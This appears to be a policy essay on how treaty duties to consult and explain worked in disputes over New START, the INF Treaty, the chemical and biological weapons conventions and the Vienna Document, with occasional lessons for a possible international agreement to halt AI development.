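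The United States responded with countermeasures, which the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called lawful, while calling Russia's suspension legally invalid. From 1 June the United States stopped sending Russia routine notices about the status and location of its treaty-limited weapons, but like Russia it kept to the central limits. The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* describes the measures as reversible, as the International Law Commission asks countermeasures to be, but they did not bring Russia back into compliance. The US State Department (2025) reported that Russia was still violating the treaty in 2024 and had failed since 2022 to convene the commission. New START's term ended on 5 February 2026, the date given in *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with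 New START Treaty*.

The duty to meet did at least let the United States announce a violation without revealing any intelligence. Without inspections, it could not be sure how many warheads Russia had deployed, but anyone could tell whether Russia had attended the meeting in Cairo. An AI halt agreement could copy this by making attendance and timely answers binding, so that refusing to talk is itself a breach. The accuser would then have a clear grievance, though it still would not know what was happening in the other side's data centres.

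### A ten-day deadline for answers

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which drafters of AI agreements have used as a model, goes much further than the American and Soviet arrangements. It has 193 parties and its own inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* sets out what a party can do if it doubts another's compliance:

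1. It asks the other state directly. The other state must reply within ten days, with enough information to resolve the doubt and an explanation of how it does so.
2. It can put the question through the OPCW's Executive Council, which forwards it within 24 hours. The accused state again has ten days.
3. If the answer is inadequate, it can ask for more. The Council may have a group of experts examine the evidence.
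4. If the doubt remains 60 days after the request to the Council, or is urgent, it can ask for a special session of the conference of all the parties.

A state can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on another party's territory without asking questions first, so in theory a violator gains little by delaying its answers. The inspected state may get only twelve hours' warning before the team arrives at its border. The Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within twelve hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part.

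In October 2021 Britain used the procedure on behalf of 45 states to ask Russia four questions about what it had done to investigate the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition politician. Navalny had been poisoned in Russia in August 2020, and OPCW-designated laboratories had identified a novichok-type nerve agent. Meier and Kelle (2021) call such a request the softest instrument the convention offers. They point out that the sponsors framed the matter as a possible failure to enforce the ban at home, which gave Russia a way to cooperate without admitting to an attack.

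Russia did not take it. Two days later it submitted a 235-page document and asked questions of its own. Britain, France, Germany and Sweden replied on 18 October. The Russian Federation (2021) accepted that these replies were on time but called them "bereft of substance". At the end of November, the UK delegation to the OPCW was still raising the four questions in its *Statement by the Delegation of the United Kingdom* (2021). Jakob reports in *Chemical arms control and disarmament* that each side considered the other's answers insufficient and that the case was still unresolved at the end of the year.

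A deadline can make a government reply, but someone still has to judge whether the reply answers the question. Under the first step of Article IX, the two sides judge that themselves, and in this case they predictably disagreed. The challenge inspection was meant for such cases, but Meier and Kelle note doubts that one would uncover anything, and they expected Russia to retaliate in kind.

Consultation also did not delay enforcement in this case. The European Union imposed sanctions over the poisoning in October 2020, and the United States did so in March and August 2021, all before the 45 states sent their questions. The convention says that parties should first try to clarify doubts among themselves "whenever possible", but Article IX does not require them to wait before imposing sanctions.

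### Two meetings on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its Article V obliges the parties only to consult and cooperate, and later conferences added a procedure that lets any party call a formal meeting of all the others. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes the two times a state has done so.

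Cuba made the first request, in 1997. It had found an infestation of a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, and suspected that an American aircraft flying over the island in October 1996 had caused it. Cuba asked the United States about a smoke cloud from the plane and was not satisfied with the answer it got about five weeks later. The parties met for three days in August 1997. Twelve states then sent in observations, and in December the British chairman reported that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", partly because the subject was technically complex and time had passed. Neither government took the matter further.

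Nobody established where the insects had come from, although this was a factual question that should have suited technical talks. Cuba asked for an investigation and the United States opposed it. Zanders suggests that the Americans could have sought independent DNA analysis of the insects. He also doubts that more time or expertise would have changed the result, because any conclusion needed the consent of every participant, including Cuba and the United States.

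Russia made the second request in June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. It accused Ukraine and the United States of running illegal biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories. It had already taken the accusation to the press and the Security Council, and Zanders found no sign that it had tried to consult either country first. On 13 June it sent the Americans a set of questions and gave them ten days to answer. They replied on time, saying that the attached documents were mostly unreadable, asking for legible copies and promising a full response within 30 days of getting them. Russia refused, and on 29 June it called for the formal meeting.

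The meeting took place in August and September. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) lists 89 participating parties and records that they met in private, kept no summary records and reached no consensus on the outcome. According to Zanders, Ukraine and the United States addressed the concerns Russia had given notice of, while Russia's delegation kept raising new ones. When the main session opened on 5 September, other delegates discovered that Russia was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the result.

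The consultation failed because Russia, the accuser, was in a hurry, not because a violator was stalling. Russia used the consultation as a step towards a complaint it had apparently already decided to make. In October it asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, but the proposal failed, with Russia and China in favour, three members against and ten abstaining.

The meeting informed the other parties, even if it changed nothing between the three governments in the dispute. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters* counted eight states that gave Russia limited support and more than five times as many that rejected its claims. Zanders thinks this outcome made it harder for Russia to persuade the Security Council two months later. A procedure that makes an accuser present its evidence to a large audience can therefore weaken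 a bad accusation, even when the accuser does not intend to listen.

### Who pays for the delay

In 1972 Jozef Goldblat, an arms control lawyer whom Zanders quotes, wrote that direct consultation is "redundant when a problem arises between friendly nations" and does not work between countries that are at war or refuse to cooperate. The 2022 meeting fits his description well, but the American and Soviet commission does not, because its members were rivals who wanted to keep their agreements and could check much of what they heard. Nearly all the good evidence that private talks resolve ambiguity comes from that commission in the 1970s.

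Krasnoyarsk is the best evidence for the stalling view, since the Soviets kept building the radar while they defended an explanation that one of their own officials had rejected. The New START dispute supports the view less clearly, because Russia gained only a few weeks by promising new dates and then openly refused to meet. In the Navalny case, Russia answered eight days early, so its tactic was to change the subject rather than stall.

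A 1976 dispute suggests one way to discourage stalling. The Soviet Union could put new missile launchers on submarines if it dismantled old ones on land. It fell behind, and admitted to the Americans that it had not finished dismantling 41 of the old launchers. The State Department's paper for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee records that the Soviets promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. They kept to both terms. Delay held up the Soviets' own submarines, whereas at Krasnoyarsk they had been able to keep building while the talks went on.

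## What happened when the United States raised INF Treaty concerns with Russia?

In May 2013 American officials privately told Russia that they suspected it of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Over the next six years the two governments held more than thirty meetings, and the United States repeated its accusation in public every year from 2014. It then gave Russia 60 days to comply before giving the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Russia kept the disputed missiles and deployed more. The procedures had more effect on America's European allies, who won a short delay at the end and in return endorsed the accusation.

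### A ban that was hard to check

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in December 1987. It banned all land-based missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft stayed legal at any range, and a government could test those on land if it fired them from a fixed launcher used only for tests.

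The disputed weapon was a cruise missile, which flies under power like a small aircraft. The treaty defined such a missile's range as the furthest it could fly before its fuel ran out. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that one test rarely shows this maximum, because a cruise missile can turn in flight or come down before its fuel runs out. Inspectors could not help because the treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in May 2001.

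Either side could call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for compliance questions. It had not met since 2003.

### From a private approach to a public finding

Russia began testing the missile in 2008 at Kapustin Yar, a range in the west of the country. The Obama administration raised its concerns with Congress in late 2011, with Russia in May 2013, about five years after testing began, and with its NATO allies in January 2014. Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state for arms control, later told Congress that the United States could not at first rule out that Russia was testing a missile for ships or aircraft, which the treaty allowed. Some senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet to protect the New START treaty, which the Senate was debating in 2010. The Congressional Research Service thinks the delay was probably because analysts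 needed data from several launches.

In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia was violating the treaty. It did not identify the missile involved or cite any evidence. President Obama wrote to President Putin at the same time and proposed talks on how Russia could return to compliance. The two sides met that September. The State Department called the exchange useful but said that Russia had not eased American concerns. Russia complained that the Americans had offered no details.

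The United States gave Russia some details in private. By 2017, according to the State Department, these included Russia's designation for the vehicle that carried the launcher, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. They did not include the missile's designation. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, consider it virtually certain that Russia could identify the missile anyway. But they call the American approach "piecemeal and opaque" and think it made the dispute harder to resolve.

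The commission met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November 2016, at American request. Reif (2016) notes in *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* that this was its first meeting in 13 years. A State Department official told Reif that the department had nothing to announce except that the meeting had taken place. In October, press reports had said that Russia was making more missiles than it needed for tests. Russia apparently began to deploy them in December.

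### Russia's complaints about American weapons

Russia denied the accusation throughout and said that the United States was the one breaking the treaty. It had three complaints:

- The United States used missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres as targets when it tested its missile defences. Russia said that these resembled banned weapons.
- American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a land-based cruise missile, in Russia's view.
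- The United States was installing a naval launcher, the Mk-41, at missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. American ships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from the same type of launcher, so Russia argued that the sites could do so too.

Two of these complaints were older than the dispute over the Russian missile, although American officials described the complaints as a diversion. Stefanovich's *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes* cites the Russian Foreign Ministry's account that it objected to the target missiles in 1999 and to armed drones in the early 2000s. Russia took the drone complaint to the Special Verification Commission. By the Russian account, the commission then stopped meeting because the United States was not prepared to address Russian concerns. Russia could have called a meeting at any time in the 13 years when the commission did not meet, but the record does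 not show that it tried.

The United States gave Russia its legal explanations at the September 2014 meeting. It argued, for example, that one of the target missiles was a research booster that did not deliver weapons. The Defense Department's own reviews found that all three programmes complied with the treaty.

Russia's complaint about the Mk-41 turned out to have some substance. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile from a launcher of this type. Stefanovich argues that the test confirmed Russia's claim about what the launchers could do. It did not show that the United States had broken the treaty, because the treaty banned a type of launcher once either side had tested or deployed one with a banned missile, and this test took place after the treaty ended. Still, a technical meeting might have dealt with Russia's concern.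 Outside experts suggested modifying the launchers so that they physically could not hold offensive missiles.

### What changed when the Americans named the missile

On 29 November 2017 Christopher Ford, an official on President Trump's National Security Council, said in a speech that the missile was the Novator 9M729, as CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports. Russia then acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but said it could not fly far enough to break the treaty.

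The two governments explain this change differently. Daniel Coats, who led the US intelligence agencies, gave the American account in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a statement prepared for a November 2018 press briefing. He said that Russia admitted the missile existed only after its name was public, and then switched to a cover story. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said in an interview that Russia had spent years trying to get the Americans to reveal the name, and gave them complete information as soon as it had the name. A Russian newspaper published the interview in December 2018, and MEMRI translated it in *Deputy FM Ryabkov*. By either account, the two sides talked for more than four years before they openly discussed the same missile.

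On 8 December 2017, the Trump administration announced that it would keep talking to Russia, impose economic penalties on the companies that made the missile, and start research on an American equivalent, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody tested or built one. The commission met for the last time from 12 to 14 December. The participants agreed that the treaty was important, but Russia repeated its denial and the talks made no progress.

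### An announcement before the formal notice

On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's violation, but also China, which had never joined the treaty and had a growing force of missiles in the banned range. The announcement had no immediate legal effect, because the six-month notice period would begin only when the United States gave formal notice, but it seems to have settled the matter politically. Ryabkov said American officials told Russia the decision was final and "not 'an invitation for dialogue'". He also said Russia had received the dates of the suspicious tests only five days before the announcement.

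Coats gave the fullest public explanation almost six weeks after the announcement. He said Russia had first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Either kind of test could look legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile, land-based missile with a banned range. Russia replied that its longest test of the 9M729, in September 2017, had covered less than 480 kilometres. Podvig and Woolf report that it also apparently denied that the fixed-launcher tests had used the 9M729. The dispute was therefore about whether the two sets of tests had involved the same missile. Podvig and Woolf believe that the United States had convincing evidence of this, but note that it never released the evidence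 to Russia or the public.

On 4 December Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, declared Russia in material breach and said that the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to compliance. He promised that the United States would not test, produce or deploy banned missiles during that time. Reuters' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018) reports that NATO members led by Germany pressed Pompeo for the delay to give diplomacy one last chance, and that NATO's foreign ministers agreed in turn to declare Russia in material breach.

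### Why Washington refused the display as proof

Russia became slightly more flexible during the 60 days. On 14 December a Foreign Ministry official suggested that Russia might discuss mutual inspections. In the interview published on 19 December, Ryabkov said that showing the Americans the missile would go beyond the treaty and was not justified. But when the two sides met in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly to a banned range. In return, it wanted the United States to show that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles.

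The Americans turned this down and demanded that Russia verifiably destroy every 9M729 and its launchers and supporting equipment. Ryabkov complained that they had come to Geneva only to read prepared statements, according to Forecast International's *Russia Rejects U.S. Demands on 9M729 Elimination* (2019). Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state who led the American side, said the Russians had offered no new information.

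Russia went ahead with a display near Moscow on 23 January, where it showed journalists and foreign military attachés a launcher and a missile container. Officers said that the 9M729 was slightly longer than an older, legal missile because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system, and that the extra length did not increase its range. The United States and most of its NATO allies stayed away. Topychkanov and Davis say in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament* that it is unclear whether the container held a missile.

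The American objection to the display was sound, because a cruise missile's range depends on its fuel load and weight, and nobody can measure either by looking at a container. Russia also could not answer the accusation about past tests by displaying a missile. Under the treaty, once one missile of a type counted as intermediate-range, every missile of that type did. An AI halt agreement would pose a similar problem, because visitors to a data centre could see rows of chips but learn little about what the chips had been used to train.

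A flight test would have been more informative, but the two sides could not agree on who would control it. RFE/RL's *U.S. Official Accuses Russia Of Stonewalling On Missile Treaty Demands* quotes Thompson as saying that the United States had given Russia a plan for a verifiable test of the missile's range. Russia responded with a plan under which it would choose the missile and the fuel, which Thompson said meant Russia was "controlling the outcome of the test."

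Ryabkov said that the Americans never asked to see the missile. The offer of a verifiable test suggests that they had some interest in its range, but by January they had said that only destroying the missile would save the treaty. A state can reject an inadequate demonstration and still look for an adequate one, but the demand for destruction left little to investigate.

### The last six months

On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the treaty and gave formal notice of withdrawal. It based the suspension on the right to suspend a treaty after a material breach, and the withdrawal on the treaty's withdrawal clause. Putin announced the same day that Russia would also suspend the treaty, and signed the order on 4 March.

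The two governments kept meeting. Their top generals talked in Vienna on 4 March, Pompeo went to Sochi in May to see Putin, and Thompson and Ryabkov met in Prague in June. None of the meetings made progress on the treaty. Throughout, NATO said that Russia could still save the treaty by destroying the missiles. Russia did not destroy them, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

### What the duties changed

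The private notice of 2013 did not stop Russia's programme. By American estimates, Russia finished its flight tests by 2015 and was deploying missiles by the end of 2016. Russia's original schedule is not public, so the notice may have slowed the work, but there is no sign that it did. By naming the missile in 2017, the United States got Russia to change what it said and gave the two sides a specific claim about range to argue over. A state that wants an answer to an accusation should therefore identify the object or event in question, even if it cannot explain how it knows.

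Consultation did not change either government's conduct. It is hard to tell how much the procedure was to blame, because the commission met for only five days in total during the dispute. Podvig and Woolf write that in the other talks, the Obama administration apparently would not engage seriously until Russia admitted the violation, even as an inadvertent one. The Americans also insisted on watching the missile's destruction, so Russia could not get rid of it quietly, as the Soviets had done with the silo net.

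The 60-day wait probably affected Russia, since Moscow refused a display in December but offered one in January. The offer fell far short of what Washington wanted, and the United States did not change its decision to withdraw. Neither side changed its position in the six months that followed, and both prepared for the end of the treaty. Russia announced in February that it would develop a new land-based missile, and the United States was ready to test one of its own within weeks of the treaty's end.

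The yearly findings had more influence in Washington than in Moscow. In 2017 Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a land-based missile with a range the treaty banned. For 2019 it required the president to state whether Russia was in material breach and whether the ban still bound the United States under American law. Publishing the accusation also made it harder for the Obama administration to pursue other agreements, because some officials realized that no new arms control initiative would win enough support at home while the dispute remained open.

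The allies' position did change. Topychkanov, Kile and Davis, in *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament*, trace how NATO's official statements hardened:

| Date | What NATO said |
|---|---|
| July 2016 | Russia should preserve the treaty through "full and verifiable compliance" |
| July 2018 | "The most plausible assessment would be that Russia is in violation" |
| 4 October 2018 | The most plausible assessment "is" that Russia is in violation |
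| 4 December 2018 | NATO's foreign ministers "strongly support" the American finding of a material breach |

Between the October and December statements, Trump announced the withdrawal, which surprised the allies, and many of them reportedly objected at a NATO meeting five days later. The United States also gave them more detailed classified data from satellites and missile tests, according to RFE/RL. On 27 November the Netherlands said it had confirmed the violation independently. Then the allies got their 60 days. The evidence probably persuaded some governments that the accusation was true, while the delay made it easier for them to support a withdrawal they had not wanted. The public record does not show which mattered more. The allies had already called the violation the most plausible explanation before Trump's announcement, so they did not simply invent the accusation afterwards to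 justify the withdrawal.

### Why the treaty was lost

The Trump administration blamed Russia. In a February 2019 fact sheet, the White House said that nearly six years of diplomacy had failed and that the United States would not "be held back while Russia cheats". Coats thought that Russia had wanted to keep the United States constrained while it quietly built its own missiles. The dates support this view. Russia went on testing after the Americans complained, deployed the missile just after the commission met, and admitted it existed only after the Americans had named it. Russia also had a motive, since its defence minister had told his American counterpart in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China.

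Podvig and Woolf put more weight on how the United States handled the complaint. Washington waited three and a half years after first approaching Russia to call a meeting of the commission, and the two sides never agreed on the basic facts, unlike in the Krasnoyarsk dispute. An earlier and more specific complaint about the 9M729 would have reached Russia before it deployed the missile, when it had less to give up. But Russia's reaction in 2017 suggests that it might only have offered the 480-kilometre explanation sooner. Podvig and Woolf themselves conclude that political commitment to arms control matters more than procedure, and they doubt that Russia was fully committed to the treaty.

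A third explanation is that the United States left for reasons that had little to do with Russia. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that the views of John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, were probably the real cause. Trump mentioned China when he announced the withdrawal, and the February fact sheet stated that China and Iran each had more than 1,000 missiles in the banned range. If this explanation is right, nothing Russia said in the commission could have saved the treaty. Ryabkov made the same argument and called the 60-day pause a "political game" for the public and the allies.

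Concern about China helps explain why the United States left the treaty when it did, but not why it accused Russia of a violation, because the administration that made the accusation wanted to keep the treaty. Jim Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage, and as late as December 2017 the Trump administration was still calling for the treaty to survive. Russia's conduct gave the United States legal grounds to leave, and the wish to match China made it more willing to use them. By the end of 2018, Topychkanov and colleagues wrote, both governments seemed inclined to let the treaty collapse.

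Mattis's assessment also implies that the long delay did not harm the United States much, because it could still counter the 9M729 with missiles on ships and aircraft. A government that suspected a rival of secretly training a powerful AI system might have no comparable way to respond, and would find six years of talks much harder to accept.

### After the treaty

When the treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy land-based missiles of the banned ranges in any region unless the United States did so there first. NATO rejected the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin proposed mutual inspections in which the United States could check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and Russia could check the launchers in Romania and Poland. Washington said in early 2022 that it was willing to discuss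 limits on these missiles, but withdrew from the wider talks after Russia invaded Ukraine (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*).

On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium. It said that its repeated warnings had "gone ignored", according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. It pointed to American deployments in Europe and Asia, including exercises with the Typhon missile system in the Philippines and Australia. Typhon fires Tomahawks from a version of the Mk-41, the launcher Russia had complained about for years.

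By then Russia had gone well beyond its own promise. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, and in August 2025 Putin said that mass production had begun. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China agreed at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

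In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had fired the 9M729, the missile that started the dispute, at Ukraine 23 times since August, Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) reports. A senior Ukrainian official said that one of them flew more than 1,200 kilometres, according to Daily Friend's *Ukraine says Russia using missile that spurred end of nuclear treaty* (2025). These claims come from a country at war with Russia, and Russia could have modified the missile after 2019. But that distance is more than twice the range Russia stated for the 9M729, and it fits the American account much better.

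## Can a 48-hour duty to explain military activity prevent a crisis?

The Vienna Document, an agreement among 57 states on military transparency, gives a government 48 hours to explain troop movements that worry another state. Ukraine and other countries used this rule to question Russia in 2014, 2021 and 2022. Russia gave partial answers in 2014 and refused to explain itself in 2021. In 2022 it ignored Ukraine's request and invaded eleven days after the deadline. The rule has not stopped a war, but it did give other governments a dated refusal to cite. That refusal was not clear evidence of a coming invasion, because Russia had also refused in 2021 and did not invade that spring.

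### What the states promised

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of Cold War conferences, includes Russia, the United States, Canada, nearly all of Europe and the former Soviet republics of Central Asia. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011) is the latest version of rules that these states first agreed in 1990. Under these rules, the states exchange data on their forces every year, announce large exercises in advance and accept up to three inspections of areas on their territory each year.

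These commitments are political, not legal. *CSBMs in the New Europe*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study of such confidence- and security-building measures, adds that the participating states still regard a violation as impermissible. But a state that ignores a request does not break international law, so the other side gains no right to take countermeasures.

The duty to explain is in Chapter III, on reducing risks. Paragraph 16 covers "unusual and unscheduled activities" by forces outside their normal peacetime locations, if the activities are militarily significant and another state has expressed concern about them. Anthony, in *The application of European confidence-building measures and confidence- and security-building measures*, sets out the first steps, and the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) describes the last:

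1. The worried state asks for an explanation. It gives the cause of its concern and, as far as it can, the type and place of the activity.
2. The other state must reply within 48 hours, answering the questions and supplying relevant information. Every participating state gets a copy of the request and the reply.
3. If the reply does not satisfy the state that asked, it can call a meeting with the other state, to take place within 48 hours. Either of them may ask other interested states to attend. The meeting is a chance to put questions in person, and it has no power to rule on the answers.
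4. Either state can ask for a meeting of all the participating states. Two OSCE bodies hold it jointly: the Permanent Council, and the Forum for Security Co-operation, which deals with military matters. This meeting can consider recommendations for calming the situation, but it cannot order anyone to withdraw troops.

The wording does not make clear whether a state must start with the smaller meeting. Dunay (2001), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, found that in practice the state requesting the explanation decides whether to do so. Even a state that takes every step can finish in about a week.

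Paragraph 16 therefore combines a duty to give reasons with a duty to consult, but it does not require a standstill, so troops can keep moving while the diplomats meet. Dunay traces this mildness to an assumption governments made in 1990. They expected that any new conflict in Europe would not come from a state's lasting and premeditated bad intentions, so international attention would be enough to change that state's behaviour.

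### How a state can call its activity routine

Under paragraph 16, each government judges for itself whether an activity is unusual, so the government asking for an explanation and the government asked for one can disagree. Dunay explains that the drafters kept the wording ambiguous on purpose, so that no significant activity would fall outside it. As a result, a government can always describe its manoeuvres as ordinary training. Sometimes it will be right, since armies train all the time and an exercise can look much like preparation for an attack.

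Other chapters of the document do have numbers. An exercise that reaches any one of these thresholds triggers the duty in that column:

| Forces involved | Advance notice to other states | Invitation to foreign observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |

The thresholds apply only to forces under a single command. Schmidt's *The Link between Conventional Arms Control and Crisis Management* says that many countries put major units under different commands to keep an activity below the thresholds. Davis's SIPRI paper *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe* reports that NATO members accused Russia of avoiding the thresholds by dividing large exercises into smaller ones, some regular and some called at short notice, each with fewer than 13,000 troops. If an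 AI halt agreement set a FLOP limit on each training run, developers could avoid it in a similar way unless the agreement defined when several small runs count as one.

Russia proposed changes to the rules several times before 2014, but according to the Arms Control Association the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended a separate treaty on conventional forces. When NATO members later wanted to update the rules, Russia refused unless NATO first gave up what Russia called a policy of containment.

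These thresholds do not limit paragraph 16. An exercise by 5,000 troops needs no advance notice, but a neighbour can still ask about it if it is unusual. However, the document does not define "militarily significant", so a government that wants to avoid answering can treat the thresholds as the definition.

### Ukraine's requests in 2014 and 2021

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. Between March and May, Canada, Estonia, Ukraine and the United States asked it to explain its military activity near the Ukrainian border. Anthony recounts that Russia left out some of the information they wanted and did not attend the meetings on 7, 17 and 30 April. Russia argued that it had answered the first requests in enough detail, given the "specificity, argumentation and credibility" of the questions. The American delegation called Russia's response inconsistent with the letter and spirit of the Vienna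 Document.

Anthony considers Russia's conduct in 2014 broadly similar to that of Western governments in 1999. In April of that year, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, Belarus asked seven states that were taking part in the operation or hosting troops for it about the campaign's legal basis, the size of the forces and how long the operation would last. Dunay found that Britain, Italy and what is now North Macedonia missed the 48-hour deadline, and that Bosnia and Herzegovina did not reply at all. The United States argued at the time that complying with requests under the document would threaten NATO's operational security. Other states usually most want answers during a military operation, when the state conducting it has an obvious reason to hide its plans.

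In the spring of 2021 Russia again massed troops near Ukraine, and Ukraine again asked for an explanation. The OSCE chair convened a first meeting on 10 April, which Russia reportedly did not attend, and all the participating states met on 14 April. Ukrinform, the Ukrainian state news agency, reported in *Escalation in eastern Ukraine* that the states expressed concern and made recommendations, while Russia refused to explain its activities.

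Later that month Russia ordered a partial withdrawal. In May it allowed Swiss inspectors to visit the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, near the border. Only OSCE states can read the inspectors' report. No public evidence connects the withdrawal to the meetings, though supporters of the mechanism could claim it as a success. By November thousands of Russian troops were deploying near the border again.

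### Two replies in February 2022

In January, Latvia asked to inspect parts of the Bryansk and Smolensk regions under the ordinary inspection rules. Russia declined, reportedly because of Covid-19. This was the first refusal that winter, and it came before anyone questioned Russia about the invasion force under paragraph 16 in February.

Ukraine sent its request on 11 February. Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up* lists the details Russia had to give, including the exact areas of activity, the end date, the units involved and their weapons. The deadline passed on 13 February without an answer, and Ukraine called for a meeting. Davis records that Russia dismissed the request as groundless and sent nobody to the consultation on 15 February or to the joint session of all the states on 18 February. By then Russia had roughly 190,000 troops around Ukraine,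 and they attacked on 24 February.

Belarus responded differently to a similar request. On 9 February, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked it for details of a joint exercise with Russia that it would host from 10 to 20 February. Belarus replied that the exercise was below the thresholds. It attended the meeting on 14 February but denied that the mechanism applied to it. In the Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022), the delegation said that its attendance "should not be construed as support" for using paragraph 16.

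The delegation then said that Belarus had voluntarily made two statements to the Forum, briefed military attachés and invited Latvia and Lithuania to observe the exercise. More than 150 media representatives had accreditation to cover it. The delegation complained that the Baltic governments had planned their next step regardless of Belarus's reply and had criticized the reply in the press. Estonia had indeed called it "insufficient" three days before the meeting. On the day of the meeting, Belarus and Ukraine agreed to let each other's observers visit their exercises.

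Ten days later Russian troops invaded Ukraine from Belarus, Russia and Crimea. The neighbours could not have learned what those troops would do after the exercise even from an accurate account of its size. Belarus's reply also gave a doubtful government more reason to wait than Russia's silence did, because Belarusisued invitations, ran press tours and offered visits. Similarly, President Macron of France said that President Putin personally assured him on 8 February that Russia would not make the crisis worse.

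### A search for an explanation that worked

A fair test needs cases in which the answer calmed the state that asked. The closest case is from 1991, during the break-up of Yugoslavia, when Austria and Italy questioned Yugoslavia about its army's operations in Slovenia. Yugoslavia answered on time, but Austria was dissatisfied and called a meeting of all the participating states, which demanded a ceasefire.

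Hungary took a quieter approach in August, after Yugoslav aircraft had repeatedly entered its airspace. It met Yugoslavia alone, in Vienna, saving the larger meeting in case the violations continued. Dunay praises this as carefully considered. However, SIPRI's study records that Yugoslav aircraft bombed the Hungarian town of Barcs on 27 October, so any reassurance Hungary took from the talks lasted only about two months.

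There is better evidence that inspections can reassure. According to Schmidt, inspections under the Vienna Document in 2014 indicated that large Russian manoeuvres away from the conflict area were not aimed at other countries. In 1999, the year Britain and Italy answered Belarus late, NATO members let Russian and Belarusian inspectors check their military preparations. This fits the American and Soviet experience with missile silos, where an explanation settled a suspicion once the accuser could check the explanation.

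Some successful explanations are probably missing from the record. A defence ministry that gets a convincing answer by telephone has no reason to send a formal request, and Dunay notes that governments often used bilateral channels with Russia to keep disagreements private. So governments tend to use paragraph 16 when ordinary contacts have already failed or when they want an audience. Schmidt counts seven uses up to the 2008 war in Georgia, most of which left the requesting state unsatisfied. That is a poor record for the formal procedure, but it is weak evidence on whether states can reassure each other by asking.

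### What others can conclude from silence

The mechanism did not stop Russia's attack in 2022. Davis concludes that the Vienna Document helped draw critical attention to Russia's build-up but could not reverse it or prevent the invasion. Schmidt had similarly concluded in the *OSCE Yearbook 2015* that European arms control as a whole had not prevented the use of force "in a single instance". Nobody can count the attacks that governments gave up because they expected questions, but a government that has already decided on war loses little by missing a meeting.

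The case for early warning is stronger. Davis thinks the document gave such warning in 2022, and Schmidt suggests that a state's failure to comply can itself be a sign of an approaching conflict. Ukraine could already see the forces it was asking about but did not know what Russia meant to do with them, and a refusal to answer could be evidence of Russia's intentions.

A state's refusal to explain its military activity is weaker evidence of a planned attack if a peaceful state would often refuse too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government puts the chance of an attack at 40 per cent and expects a state planning one to refuse nine times in ten. If a peaceful state would refuse only one time in ten, a refusal should raise the government's estimate to about 86 per cent. If a peaceful state would refuse six times in ten, the estimate should rise to only 50 per cent. Russia in 2022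 was closer to the second case, because it had skipped the meetings in 2014 and 2021, and the second absence came shortly before a partial withdrawal.

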